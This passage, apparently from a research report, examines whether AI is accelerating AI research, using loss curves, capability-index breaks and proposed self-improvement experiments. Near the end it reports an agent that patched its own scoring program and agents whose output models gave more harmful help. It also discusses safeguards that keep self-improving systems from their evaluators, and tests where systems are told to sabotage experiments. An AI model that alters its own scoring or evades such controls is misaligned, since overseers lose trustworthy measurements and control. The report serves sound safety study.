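| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.43 | 11% | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.68 | 23% | 0.38 | 0.19 |

If research effort triples each year, efficiency must grow about sevenfold a year for the product to pass one with fourfold uplift, and about fiftyfold with twofold uplift. Faster growth in research effort lowers the product, because the same progress then took more effort to achieve. With fourfold uplift, if effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, the product would be below one even if efficiency grew tenfold.

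Another weakness of the one case above the threshold is that it treats a fourfold uplift of the staff as a fourfold rise in research effort, although effort also includes compute. Under Redwood Research's formula, effort rises only 2.1-fold, u is about 5 percent, and the product falls from 1.18 to 0.65.

The other weakness is that tenfold growth in efficiency fits poorly with a v of 6.5. METR had tested Opus 4.8 by July 2026, so Claude's 16-point gain took at most 17 months. At a v of 6.5, tenfold yearly growth in efficiency would have added about 21 points in that time, or 19 in 15 months, even with no increase in training compute. So efficiency probably grew more slowly at Anthropic, or v is lower. A v of 5 would fit the 17 months, but it raises the threshold to nearly 10 percent, just above what the fourfold estimate supports. The dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found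 also suggests a lower v, because better algorithms add less capability when training compute stays fixed.

### Is the response rising?

An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If uplift had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the rate over the last 4 would be 17 percent, above the threshold even with r at 1. Cunningham and colleagues think u is probably rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

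The code figures allow a rough test. Kwa reports that output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. If uplift is again the square root of output, it rose from 1 to 1.6 and then to 2.8. If half of the 16 ECI points came in each period, which is a guess, u was about 6 percent in the first and 7 percent in the second. The increase is small, and different timing of the capability gains could erase it or make it much larger.

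METR's pilot is better suited to the question because it compares two models directly. If research as a whole had sped up 1.8-fold, as the participants did, the gain would meet the 15 percent threshold only if Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 were less than about 4 ECI points apart, or about 2 points with the correction for compute. A single optimisation task is not enough to answer the question, but repeating the experiment with several models and more varied research tasks would give a much better estimate of u than surveys do.

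ECI scores may not track usefulness closely. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks at Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A one-point rise in ECI from one model to another could therefore bring a large gain in research for one pair of models and almost none for another pair.

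### What OpenAI's computing bill adds

The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. It could have risen from 0.05 to 5 percent, or from 0.5 to 50 percent. The share also measures how much compute the agents use rather than what they achieve, so an agent that fails ten times before it succeeds adds more to it than one that succeeds immediately.

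Still, the figure affects both r and u. Running coding agents is part of research effort, and it has grown far faster than threefold a year. If it makes up 10 percent of research spending and grew 100-fold over a year while everything else tripled, research effort grew about 4.3-fold. This would raise the threshold from 15 to 20 percent if efficiency triples each year, and from 7 to 10 percent if efficiency grows tenfold.

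But heavier use of agents also makes research more responsive to their capability. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating u as

u = γ × (share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers)

where γ (gamma) is how much one ECI point is worth compared with simply running more copies. Older data put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so a one-point better model is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies of the old one. If running AI researchers takes 10 percent of the research budget, u is only 1.5 to 3 percent, well below the 9 percent from the staff survey. To reach the 15 percent threshold, at least half the budget would have to go to running them.

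The estimates of γ come from 2023, before coding agents were common, and the method assumes that companies divide their budgets sensibly. No company has published the share of its research budget that goes to running AI researchers. But if γ stays the same, u grows in proportion to that share, which, judging by OpenAI's figure, appears to have risen very quickly from almost nothing.

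## Can the returns be read from how fast AI is improving?

If AI is speeding up AI research, capability should rise faster than growth in staff and compute can explain. Anyone with a dated list of models and their scores can look for such an acceleration without relying on engineers' estimates of how much time AI saves them. Several accelerations have appeared since 2024, but each could have other causes, and AI companies publish little of the data needed to rule them out.

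### Why loss should fall ever more slowly

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the prediction error that contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun must reduce to 3.28. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same for every other token, and averages the results. At a loss of 0.69, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of one half.

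In a standard scaling law, loss has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and a gap above the floor that shrinks as compute grows:

loss = floor + k / C^α

Here C is effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and k and α are constants. According to Epoch AI (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap starts at 0.40 and each fivefold increase in compute removes 10 percent of it. The gap then falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. Even a constant yearly fall would require effective compute to grow by a larger factor each year, so an accelerating fall needs a special explanation.

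### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of 13 base models that the company had trained since GPT-3.5. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), reports the losses on a fixed set of code that OpenAI had taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. Pachocki hoped that companies would use this measure to agree on safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values, and the typical probabilities can be calculated from them.

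| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

Loss did not fall steadily between these points. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Only GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better in between, scoring about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, is far ahead of GPT-5.2, and an unreleased model is even further ahead.

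Writing for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. Between the break and the release of GPT-6.2, the second line falls by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. If the new rate continued, OpenAI's pretraining loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months.

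The factor of seven is less certain than the fall itself. METR's range is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The slow line also averages a steep drop and a long plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, slightly more than the line's total fall from late 2022 to the break. A single line from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model instead falls by about 0.06 a year, and the recent pace is less than three times that.

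It is also unclear how much OpenAI's methods had to improve to lower the loss by 0.12. Suppose the loss fell from 0.88 to 0.76, and each fivefold increase in effective compute removes 10 percent of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. If the floor is 0.48, effective compute had to rise about 230-fold in nine months. If the floor is zero, a ninefold rise was enough. Ordinary growth, with training compute rising fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, would bring a similar 7.6-fold rise over nine months. A floor of zero is unrealistic, but the example shows that the same fall in loss could reflect either a burst of discoveries or a return to normal after a slump.

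### What could have caused the break

The slump has a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all the methods its researchers had found in the meantime and use computing power that had become available. A few overlapping training runs, each larger than the last, would then produce a steep fall over five or six months. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, and it fits the plateau well. It also implies that the fall will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

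Anthropic's loss record gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A company whose loss had kept falling would have less to catch up on. But if Anthropic's loss really did start falling faster, OpenAI's backlog cannot be the full explanation. The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable.

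AI-assisted research probably did not start the break. A model released in February 2026 depends on methods researchers chose months earlier, when coding agents were much less useful. AI could have contributed more to models released later that year. Pachocki expects the larger effect in the future. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

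A change in training data could also lower this loss. Raschka mentions that developers choose how much code to include in pretraining. If OpenAI increased the share of code in 2026, its models would have become better at predicting code, but perhaps not at predicting anything else.

Other doubts concern the measurement. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the scores may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits a file into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicts the file as well as before will have an 11 percent higher loss per token. Such an increase would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the break look sharper. It would not explain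 why loss fell from one 2026 model to the next, unless the tokenizer changed again.

A test set made of company code raises a further problem, because AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its code is unusually easy for that model, and others trained on similar text, to predict. OpenAI's test set is fixed, so its share of AI-written code cannot have grown. But if that share is large, newer models may do well partly because they resemble the models that wrote the code. If AI wrote 60 percent of the test set, this resemblance would have to lower the loss on the AI-written part by 0.20 to produce the whole fall of 0.12. That is more than twice the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. So AI-written code may well exaggerate the break, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

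OpenAI could test most of these explanations with data it probably has.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More training compute | Loss plotted against training compute instead of date, which Raschka has asked for |
| A backlog of delayed work | When researchers found each improvement, and whether loss keeps falling as fast in 2027 |
| More code in the training data | The same models' losses on other kinds of text |
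| AI-written code in the test set | Separate losses for code by people and by AI |
| AI-assisted research | Efficiency gains relative to staff and experimental compute, before and after agents came into heavy use |

### What loss leaves out

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values loss as a way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Techkoll reports Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability scores a lot but barely changed the loss.

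OpenAI's models show how large this omission is. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. On the public ECI, the gap is about 18 points, more than a year of progress at the recent rate. A feedback loop that worked mainly through reinforcement learning could therefore become very strong without affecting the loss curve.

The ECI also shows no break to match the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro led the index in December 2025 with 155 points, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September 2026. That is about 14 points a year, the same pace as since late 2024. METR's capability index shows no break either, according to Techkoll. In a research note, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as reasoning written out before an answer.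 Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat. OpenAI may have made most of its gains through that skill until 2025 and through pretraining in 2026, so that the total rose steadily. METR presents this only as a possible explanation. If it is right, OpenAI's loss is a poor guide to the overall pace in both periods.

### Breaks in capability scores

The ECI did speed up in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its frontier rose by 6 points a year with ordinary models and has risen by 14 a year since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics scores.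 The best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual coding tasks with only five attempts and no tools. Companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task, so the acceleration may be limited to areas where they did.

Anthropic looked for a newer break in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company keeps its own version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so the scores are not comparable with public ones. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its scores and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The answer depended heavily on where the second line began:

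| Second line begins at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

*Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the score rose from about 153 to 161 in the two months before Mythos Preview, a gain that used to take six months. The 4.28 figure therefore depends almost entirely on one model. The lower figure has held up better, since METR's trend for the same index in October was about 29 points a year.

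Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations for the jump: chance, an unusually large training run, general agentic skills that make each further gain easier, and AI speeding up Anthropic's researchers. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large, and Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every few months. He doubted that AI assistance caused the jump, because even the staff's estimates of how much AI helped them implied less than a doubling of the pace, while the jump looked like a tripling.

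Later models showed a faster pace as well as a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a one-time jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Anthropic's models also improved faster on the public scores, gaining about 11 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 and 23 a year from Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. But the pace rose less among models named Opus, from about 14 points a year before Opus 4.5 to between 17 and 18 after it, so much of the apparent acceleration came from a new family of models. Each rate is calculated from only two models, whose scores are uncertain by 2 or 3 points.

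Reinforcement learning could also explain Anthropic's steeper slope. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on LessWrong, responds to METR's report on Anthropic by comparing the company with OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once and Anthropic caught up, so the frontier as a whole did not double twice. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were too weak in 2024. Nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speed-up could not be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. This is a serious objection to reading the 2025 break as feedback, because a company that adopted the method late would show a break while AI assistance was also growing.

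### Breaks in task length

Task length, which METR measures in expert time, is also an uneven scale of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved at a steady pace would seem to improve faster on entering the 2-to-30-minute range and more slowly on leaving it.

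The overall trend is otherwise fairly robust to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, though individual task lengths changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR's more skilled experts did the harder tasks. The human times for those tasks would then be too short, which would affect recent models most. By April, Mythos Preview had also exceeded the test's range, since Todd's extrapolation gave it a task length of about 40 hours and the longest task took 30.

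### How much feedback does a break imply?

A company's progress could double in speed and then stay at the new pace for several reasons. In Burtsev's model, the loop multiplies steady growth by 1 / (1 − R), where R is the reproduction number. The pace would double if R rose from 0 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 0.75, or if R stayed the same and staff and compute began to grow twice as fast. None of these cases is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the pace keeps rising.

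A pace of improvement that keeps rising is hard to distinguish from a one-time increase in pace until long afterwards. Suppose one path gains a steady 14 ECI points a year, while another starts at that pace but speeds up by 20 percent a year. The paths are only 1.4 points apart after one year and 5.8 after two, while the 90 percent interval for Claude Opus 5's score spans almost 6 points. In Epoch AI's comparison, several curves that keep accelerating also predicted the data well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate more than a year and a half after reasoning models appeared. Relying on release dates adds further delay, since companies may use their best models internally first.

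A trend gives some information about the loop as a whole. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: from capability to research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort back to capability. Progress at Anthropic became about twice as fast while training compute grew no faster than before. Unless hiring or the growth of experimental compute sped up a lot, at least one link must be stronger than he had thought. If AI provided little extra labour, research effort must produce more progress than expected, perhaps because ideas had become easier to find. Davidson moved moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, but thinks it "could still go either way", because a shortage of compute may only start to matter at higher speeds.

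To separate the links, researchers would need to know how much training compute, experimental compute, staff time and AI labour went into each model. METR saw some of Anthropic's internal evidence on these questions, but reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it.

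## What experiment would measure the returns directly?

Researchers can't separate the links of the self-improvement loop using a company's history, because the company's staff, chips and models all changed together. In an experiment, they can change one of these and hold the others fixed. The four main designs require anything from a few hours of managers' time to several training runs of a frontier model. The most informative is a closed loop in which each improved system does the next round of research, compared with a control in which the researcher stays the same.

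### A ladder of model generations

The simplest design gives successive models the same research problem, starting code and budget. It estimates u, the response of research effort to capability. Scores have to be converted into effort first, and one way is to ask how much more an older model must spend to get as far as a newer one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older model needs $3,000 to match what the newer one achieves with $1,000, and that the newer one scores 8 points higher on the ECI. Then

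u = ln(3) / 8 ≈ 0.14

or 14 percent per point, just under the 15 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculate as the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. This figure would describe research that agents do alone. In a company where people still do much of the work, u would probably be lower.

*RSI Arena* (2026) describes a test close to this design. Ten frontier models each spent up to six days post-training the same base model, with the same budget on a shared cluster. The resulting models were scored on 20 benchmarks and rated by people. The benchmark scores and human ratings had a correlation of 0.73, so a model's ranking depends partly on how success is defined. The test also compared rival models rather than generations of one family, which makes it hard to say how much capability separates one model from the next. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) similarly scores models on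 autonomous language-model research, using published, human and frontier-model results as reference points.

In *RSI Arena*, Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 of its 144 hours. Models given equal budgets may therefore use different amounts of them, so a ladder should record each model's best result at every level of budget used, not just at the end.

A research institute could afford a ladder. Ten runs for each of five generations would cost up to $500,000 if each run were capped at $10,000, the most that METR allowed in its NanoGPT test. The ladder's main flaw, which the benchmarks described earlier share, is that it doesn't measure hardening, so it can't show whether improvements grow or die away.

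### A closed loop with a frozen researcher

To measure hardening and feedback together, an experiment has to use the system improved in one round as the researcher in the next. In round one, a system improves a copy of itself. In round two, two arms try to improve that copy further, so the remaining improvements are equally hard to find in both. The original system does the research in the frozen arm, and the improved copy does it in the updated arm. If the gain in the frozen arm is smaller than the gain in round one, the drop is due to hardening. If the updated arm gains more than the frozen arm, the difference is due to feedback.

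Feedback divided by hardening is the reproduction number R of Burtsev, who had to choose illustrative values for both because no direct estimates existed.

This invented example measures capability in log points, so a gain of 0.10 means the system can do a fixed set of tasks for about 10 percent less money.

| | Gain in round one | Gain in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen arm | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Updated arm | 0.10 | 0.09 |

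The frozen arm gives the hardening, and the comparison between the arms gives the feedback. Both are rates per log point of capability, so we divide by the 0.10 gained in round one:

hardening = ln(0.10 / 0.08) / 0.10 ≈ 2.23

feedback = ln(0.09 / 0.08) / 0.10 ≈ 1.18

R = 1.18 / 2.23 ≈ 0.53

The better researcher makes up for about half of the hardening, so the gains die away.

Without the frozen arm, we would see only that the gain fell from 0.10 to 0.09. That drop could come from mild hardening with no feedback, which would make R zero, or from severe hardening that strong feedback almost cancels, which would put R close to one. The updated arm alone is enough to tell whether R is above the threshold of one, because that happens exactly when the second gain is larger than the first. We need the frozen arm to measure how far R is from the threshold.

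The estimate tolerates very little noise. In the next table, only the updated arm's second gain changes.

| Updated arm's second gain | Feedback | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.085 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 0.090 | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| 0.095 | 1.72 | 0.77 |
| 0.100 | 2.23 | 1.00 |
| 0.110 | 3.18 | 1.43 |

An error of 0.01, or about one percent of capability, can make a loop halfway to the threshold look like one with no feedback or one exactly at the threshold. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, telling an average gain of 0.09 from one of 0.10 at two standard errors would take about 32 runs of each.

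Longer rounds help more than extra runs. If hardening and feedback stay the same but round one gains 0.40 instead of 0.10, the frozen arm gains about 0.16 in round two and the updated arm about 0.26. The updated arm's gain then falls by 0.14 between rounds rather than 0.01, so one run of each round could be enough to detect the fall if the noise hasn't grown. But the estimate then averages over a wide range of capability, and a long round is more likely to reach the limit of what the task allows.

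From round three on, the arms would start from different code, and the frozen arm might have easier improvements left. Experimenters can avoid this by always giving the researcher in each arm the updated arm's code. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their hyperagents when they swapped the improver and the starting agent separately.

The cost depends on what the loop improves. If each round trains a new model, a single estimate of R takes three training runs, one in the first round and two in the second. Thirty repeats at frontier scale would be prohibitively expensive. The affordable versions rewrite a scaffold around a fixed model. Keeping the model fixed is the design's main practical flaw, because the model limits how far a scaffold can improve, and the loop people worry about would replace the model too.

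### The small loops that exist

In the Darwin Gödel Machine comparison, roughly 40 percent of the gain came from updating the editor. Other groups have since included a frozen researcher in their experiments. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) let coding agents rewrite themselves for ten generations and used a control in which the initial agent made every edit. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) reports a similar comparison for agents on a task called Combat. *Skill∞* (2026) studies a system that improves the instructions agents follow, and compares the original improvement procedure with one the system has refined. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent for AI research.

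| Test | Frozen researcher | Updated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| *SelfSearch*, DeepSeek models | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| *SelfSearch*, GPT models | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| *SelfImprove-Bench* | 1.207 | 1.326 |
| *Skill∞* | 55.9% | 60.7% |
| AIDE² | 0.782 | 0.780 |

The updated researcher usually does slightly better. In *SelfImprove-Bench* the starting score was 0.751, so the frozen researcher achieved almost four fifths of the total gain. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, mentions a system in which changing the improvement method did not help in every setting. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) says that no study of physical robots has yet isolated a gain from recursion, and proposes a two-round test to look for one.

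The AIDE² test is the closest to the design above. In the eight-day main run, a research agent built by Weco AI's staff proposed 99 rewrites of a simpler agent. Seven of them raised the simpler agent's hidden score, from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues then ran an "ignition test". They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and tested whether it was better at improving itself further than the human-built agent was. Each did three runs of 50 steps. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but their final scores were almost the same.

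Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that more runs would be prohibitively expensive. Part of the problem is that noise affects both how an agent performs on a task and which agent the loop keeps, so a lucky score can make a worse agent the starting point for everything that follows. The final averages, including the main run's, were also all close to 0.78, which may be about the highest score a scaffold can get from the fixed model inside it. If so, even a much better researcher would have finished no higher.

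*SelfSearch* is cheap enough to repeat. With DeepSeek models, the updated agents led by 2.9 points, or three or four tasks out of 120. Yang and colleagues say further work should check how consistent such gains are across independent searches. The DeepSeek search cost $4.03, and testing its two final agents on 120 tasks cost about the same. If the control costs as much, repeating both arms 30 times would cost around $500. Yang and colleagues saved every agent from the ten generations but compared the two arms only at the end. Scoring the intermediate agents in both arms would give a first estimate of hardening and feedback at each step.

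An experimenter also has to check that the updated researcher has really changed. *SelfImprove-Bench* found that agents with permission to edit all their code kept no changes to the part that makes improvements. When agents were explicitly invited to change that part, such changes made up 20 to 45 percent of the modifications they kept.

No AI company has published a test of this kind on the training of its frontier models.

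### Random assignment in a working laboratory

Companies could get closer to real research by running trials with their own teams. METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 randomly assigned model versions to people, but it covered only one eight-hour task. A company could give different versions to whole teams for several months and compare their progress. This would measure u including what a benchmark leaves out, such as choosing projects and waiting for experiments.

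The model versions should differ widely in capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 teams get an older model and 20 a newer one, and that the logarithm of a team's output has a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the groups' mean log output then has a standard error of about 0.16. If the models are 4 ECI points apart and progress is proportional to effort, the expected difference is 0.36 if u is 9 percent per point and 0.60 if u is 15 percent. These two expected differences are only 1.5 standard errors apart. With 8 points between the models, they would be 3 standard errors apart, which is enough to distinguish a loop below the threshold from one at it.

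Ho and Whitfill would instead assign computing budgets at random and measure how much each researcher discovers. Cunningham and colleagues would vary both labour and experimental compute to show how well each can replace the other, which the historical data did not settle.

Trials like these are expensive because a company would have to deny some teams its best model or chips they could use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest assigning AI labour instead of human labour as a cheaper substitute. The main flaw in such experiments is that teams in one company share code and ideas. If a team with extra compute finds a better training method, the other teams will soon use it too, and the measured effect of the extra compute will be too small. Keeping the teams apart would solve this but slow the company's research.

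### Asking managers

The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. For example, a manager might expect 1.2, 1.3 and 1.8 times as much progress, respectively.

The answer for doubling both researchers and compute gives λ, the elasticity of new improvements to research effort. If twice the effort produces 1.8 times the progress, λ is ln(1.8) / ln(2), or about 0.85. The other answers show how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other. If the elasticity of substitution were one, the effects of doubling each input alone would multiply to the effect of doubling both. Here they multiply to 1.56, less than 1.8, so extra researchers add more progress when compute also increases. The elasticity of substitution is therefore below one, and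 a shortage of compute would hold back an automated laboratory.

Managers may be wrong, though. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed by a factor of about 1.4, even though they had just done the work. Few managers have seen their staff double while their compute stayed the same. The effect of a doubling is also weak evidence of what would happen if automation multiplied research labour a thousandfold. A company could test its managers' judgement by collecting their answers and then doubling the inputs of a few randomly chosen teams.

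### What makes a good task

The results of both the ladder and the closed loop depend a lot on the choice of task. The task should resemble the work that improves frontier models, since skill at puzzles may not carry over to that work. It should also take little time and compute to check, because the results are noisy and each measurement must be repeated many times. These requirements conflict, because the most realistic test of a training idea is a large training run.

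Returns should be steady enough that neither arm runs out of improvements during the experiment. Otherwise both arms finish at the same ceiling, as may have happened with AIDE². Shorter runs can prevent this. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a test of rewritten improvement methods in which each method got fewer generations than before, to avoid a known plateau. But shorter runs also produce smaller gains, which are harder to distinguish from noise.

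If researchers know how many hours of skilled human work the same improvement takes, they can convert an agent's gain into those hours. Even for the NanoGPT speedrun, which has a public record of human effort, the estimate of those hours could be off by a factor of more than 1.5 in either direction.

Finally, the solution should not be in the models' training data. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* proposes "shadow evaluations", in which agents work on a question that researchers have already answered. The agents haven't trained on the results and can't find them online, and the experts who spent months on the question judge their work. But the study covered only two papers, and the experts knew which work came from an AI and may have preferred their own approach. The essay also acknowledges that its authors' known scepticism about recursive self-improvement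 could have influenced the research. Judgements like these are too slow and subjective to repeat dozens of times.

Private training problems inside AI companies would probably work best. They are real and unpublished, and the companies know roughly how much staff time went into solving them.

### Measuring the links separately

Researchers can measure parts of the loop even if nobody can afford to run all of it. Besides random compute budgets, Ho and Whitfill propose two kinds of training experiment. One would combine older and newer algorithms with older and newer data to see how much progress comes from data alone. If most progress does, they would consider an intelligence explosion less likely. The other would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would help show how much a compute shortage matters.

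Other missing numbers are already in companies' accounts. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration and list data for companies to publish on each factor in it.

| Factor | Data requested |
|---|---|
| Return to research effort, r | Training compute of models since 2024; research staff by role and seniority; spending on experimental compute; total research spending with an index of input prices |
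| Response of research effort to capability, u | Spending on running AI researchers; randomised trials of more capable models; agents' results on real training problems |
| Response of capability to efficiency, v | Estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training |

Spending on running AI researchers may be the most valuable item, because it affects both r and u.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics covering both oversight and speed. Several would help estimate the returns, including how much the compute needed for a given performance falls each year, how compute is divided between activities, and the number of researchers. They also suggest giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI systems alone and mixed teams. If mixed teams stop outperforming AI systems alone, people no longer add much to that kind of work. Chan and colleagues rate these trials as moderately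 feasible because skilled participants are expensive and human results are hard to compare from one year to the next.

No single metric on the list measures the returns, and most would rise with automation even if the feedback were weak. Cunningham and colleagues' requests are better for estimating the threshold, while Chan and colleagues' metrics are better for showing whether people can still check what the automated researchers do.

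### Secrecy and the risk of running the loop

Only AI companies have enough compute for a realistic test, and they have commercial reasons not to publish the results. For example, competitors could use a breakdown of a company's compute spending to see where it expects progress. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. Totals would hide differences between companies but still help to estimate R for the whole field.

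The closed loop raises a more serious problem, because measuring self-improvement well requires a system that is good at improving itself. The danger is limited if the system only changes the scaffold around a fixed model. If each round trained a new model and R were above one, the company would have built the process it meant to study and would have a strong reason to continue. The simplest precaution is to stop after two rounds, which are enough for an estimate.

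The other safeguards aim to keep the system away from its own controls. Yang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers without network access. The agents could rewrite all their own code, but they could not reach the program that ran them, set their limits and recorded their actions. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise keeps the evaluator and the final release decision beyond what its system can edit. The system's rewrite of one of its improvement procedures takes effect only if the actual changes match the ones it declared.

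AIDE² shows why this matters for the measurement as well as for safety. One task's scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed, and an evolved agent added a patch to prevent the crashes. The patch was helpful, but it means the agent could affect its own scoring. Such an agent may also be able to inflate its scores, and the inflated gains would look like feedback.

A loop that rewards only capability can also make its products less safe. Safety was not part of the task in *RSI Arena*, and three of the agents produced models that gave more harmful help than the base model. The robot experiment guarded against this by accepting a new improvement method only if it produced better results and was no less safe, and by rejecting any method that included an instruction to weaken a check.

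Chan and colleagues would also test the people and monitoring tools that oversee the loop. In a controlled copy of the research environment, the company would tell an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws, then count how many attempts its oversight caught. This test can't show how often a system would try this without instructions, so they would also track real incidents. A company could do both before it lets an improved system start the second round.

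## Would returns measured near human level hold beyond it?

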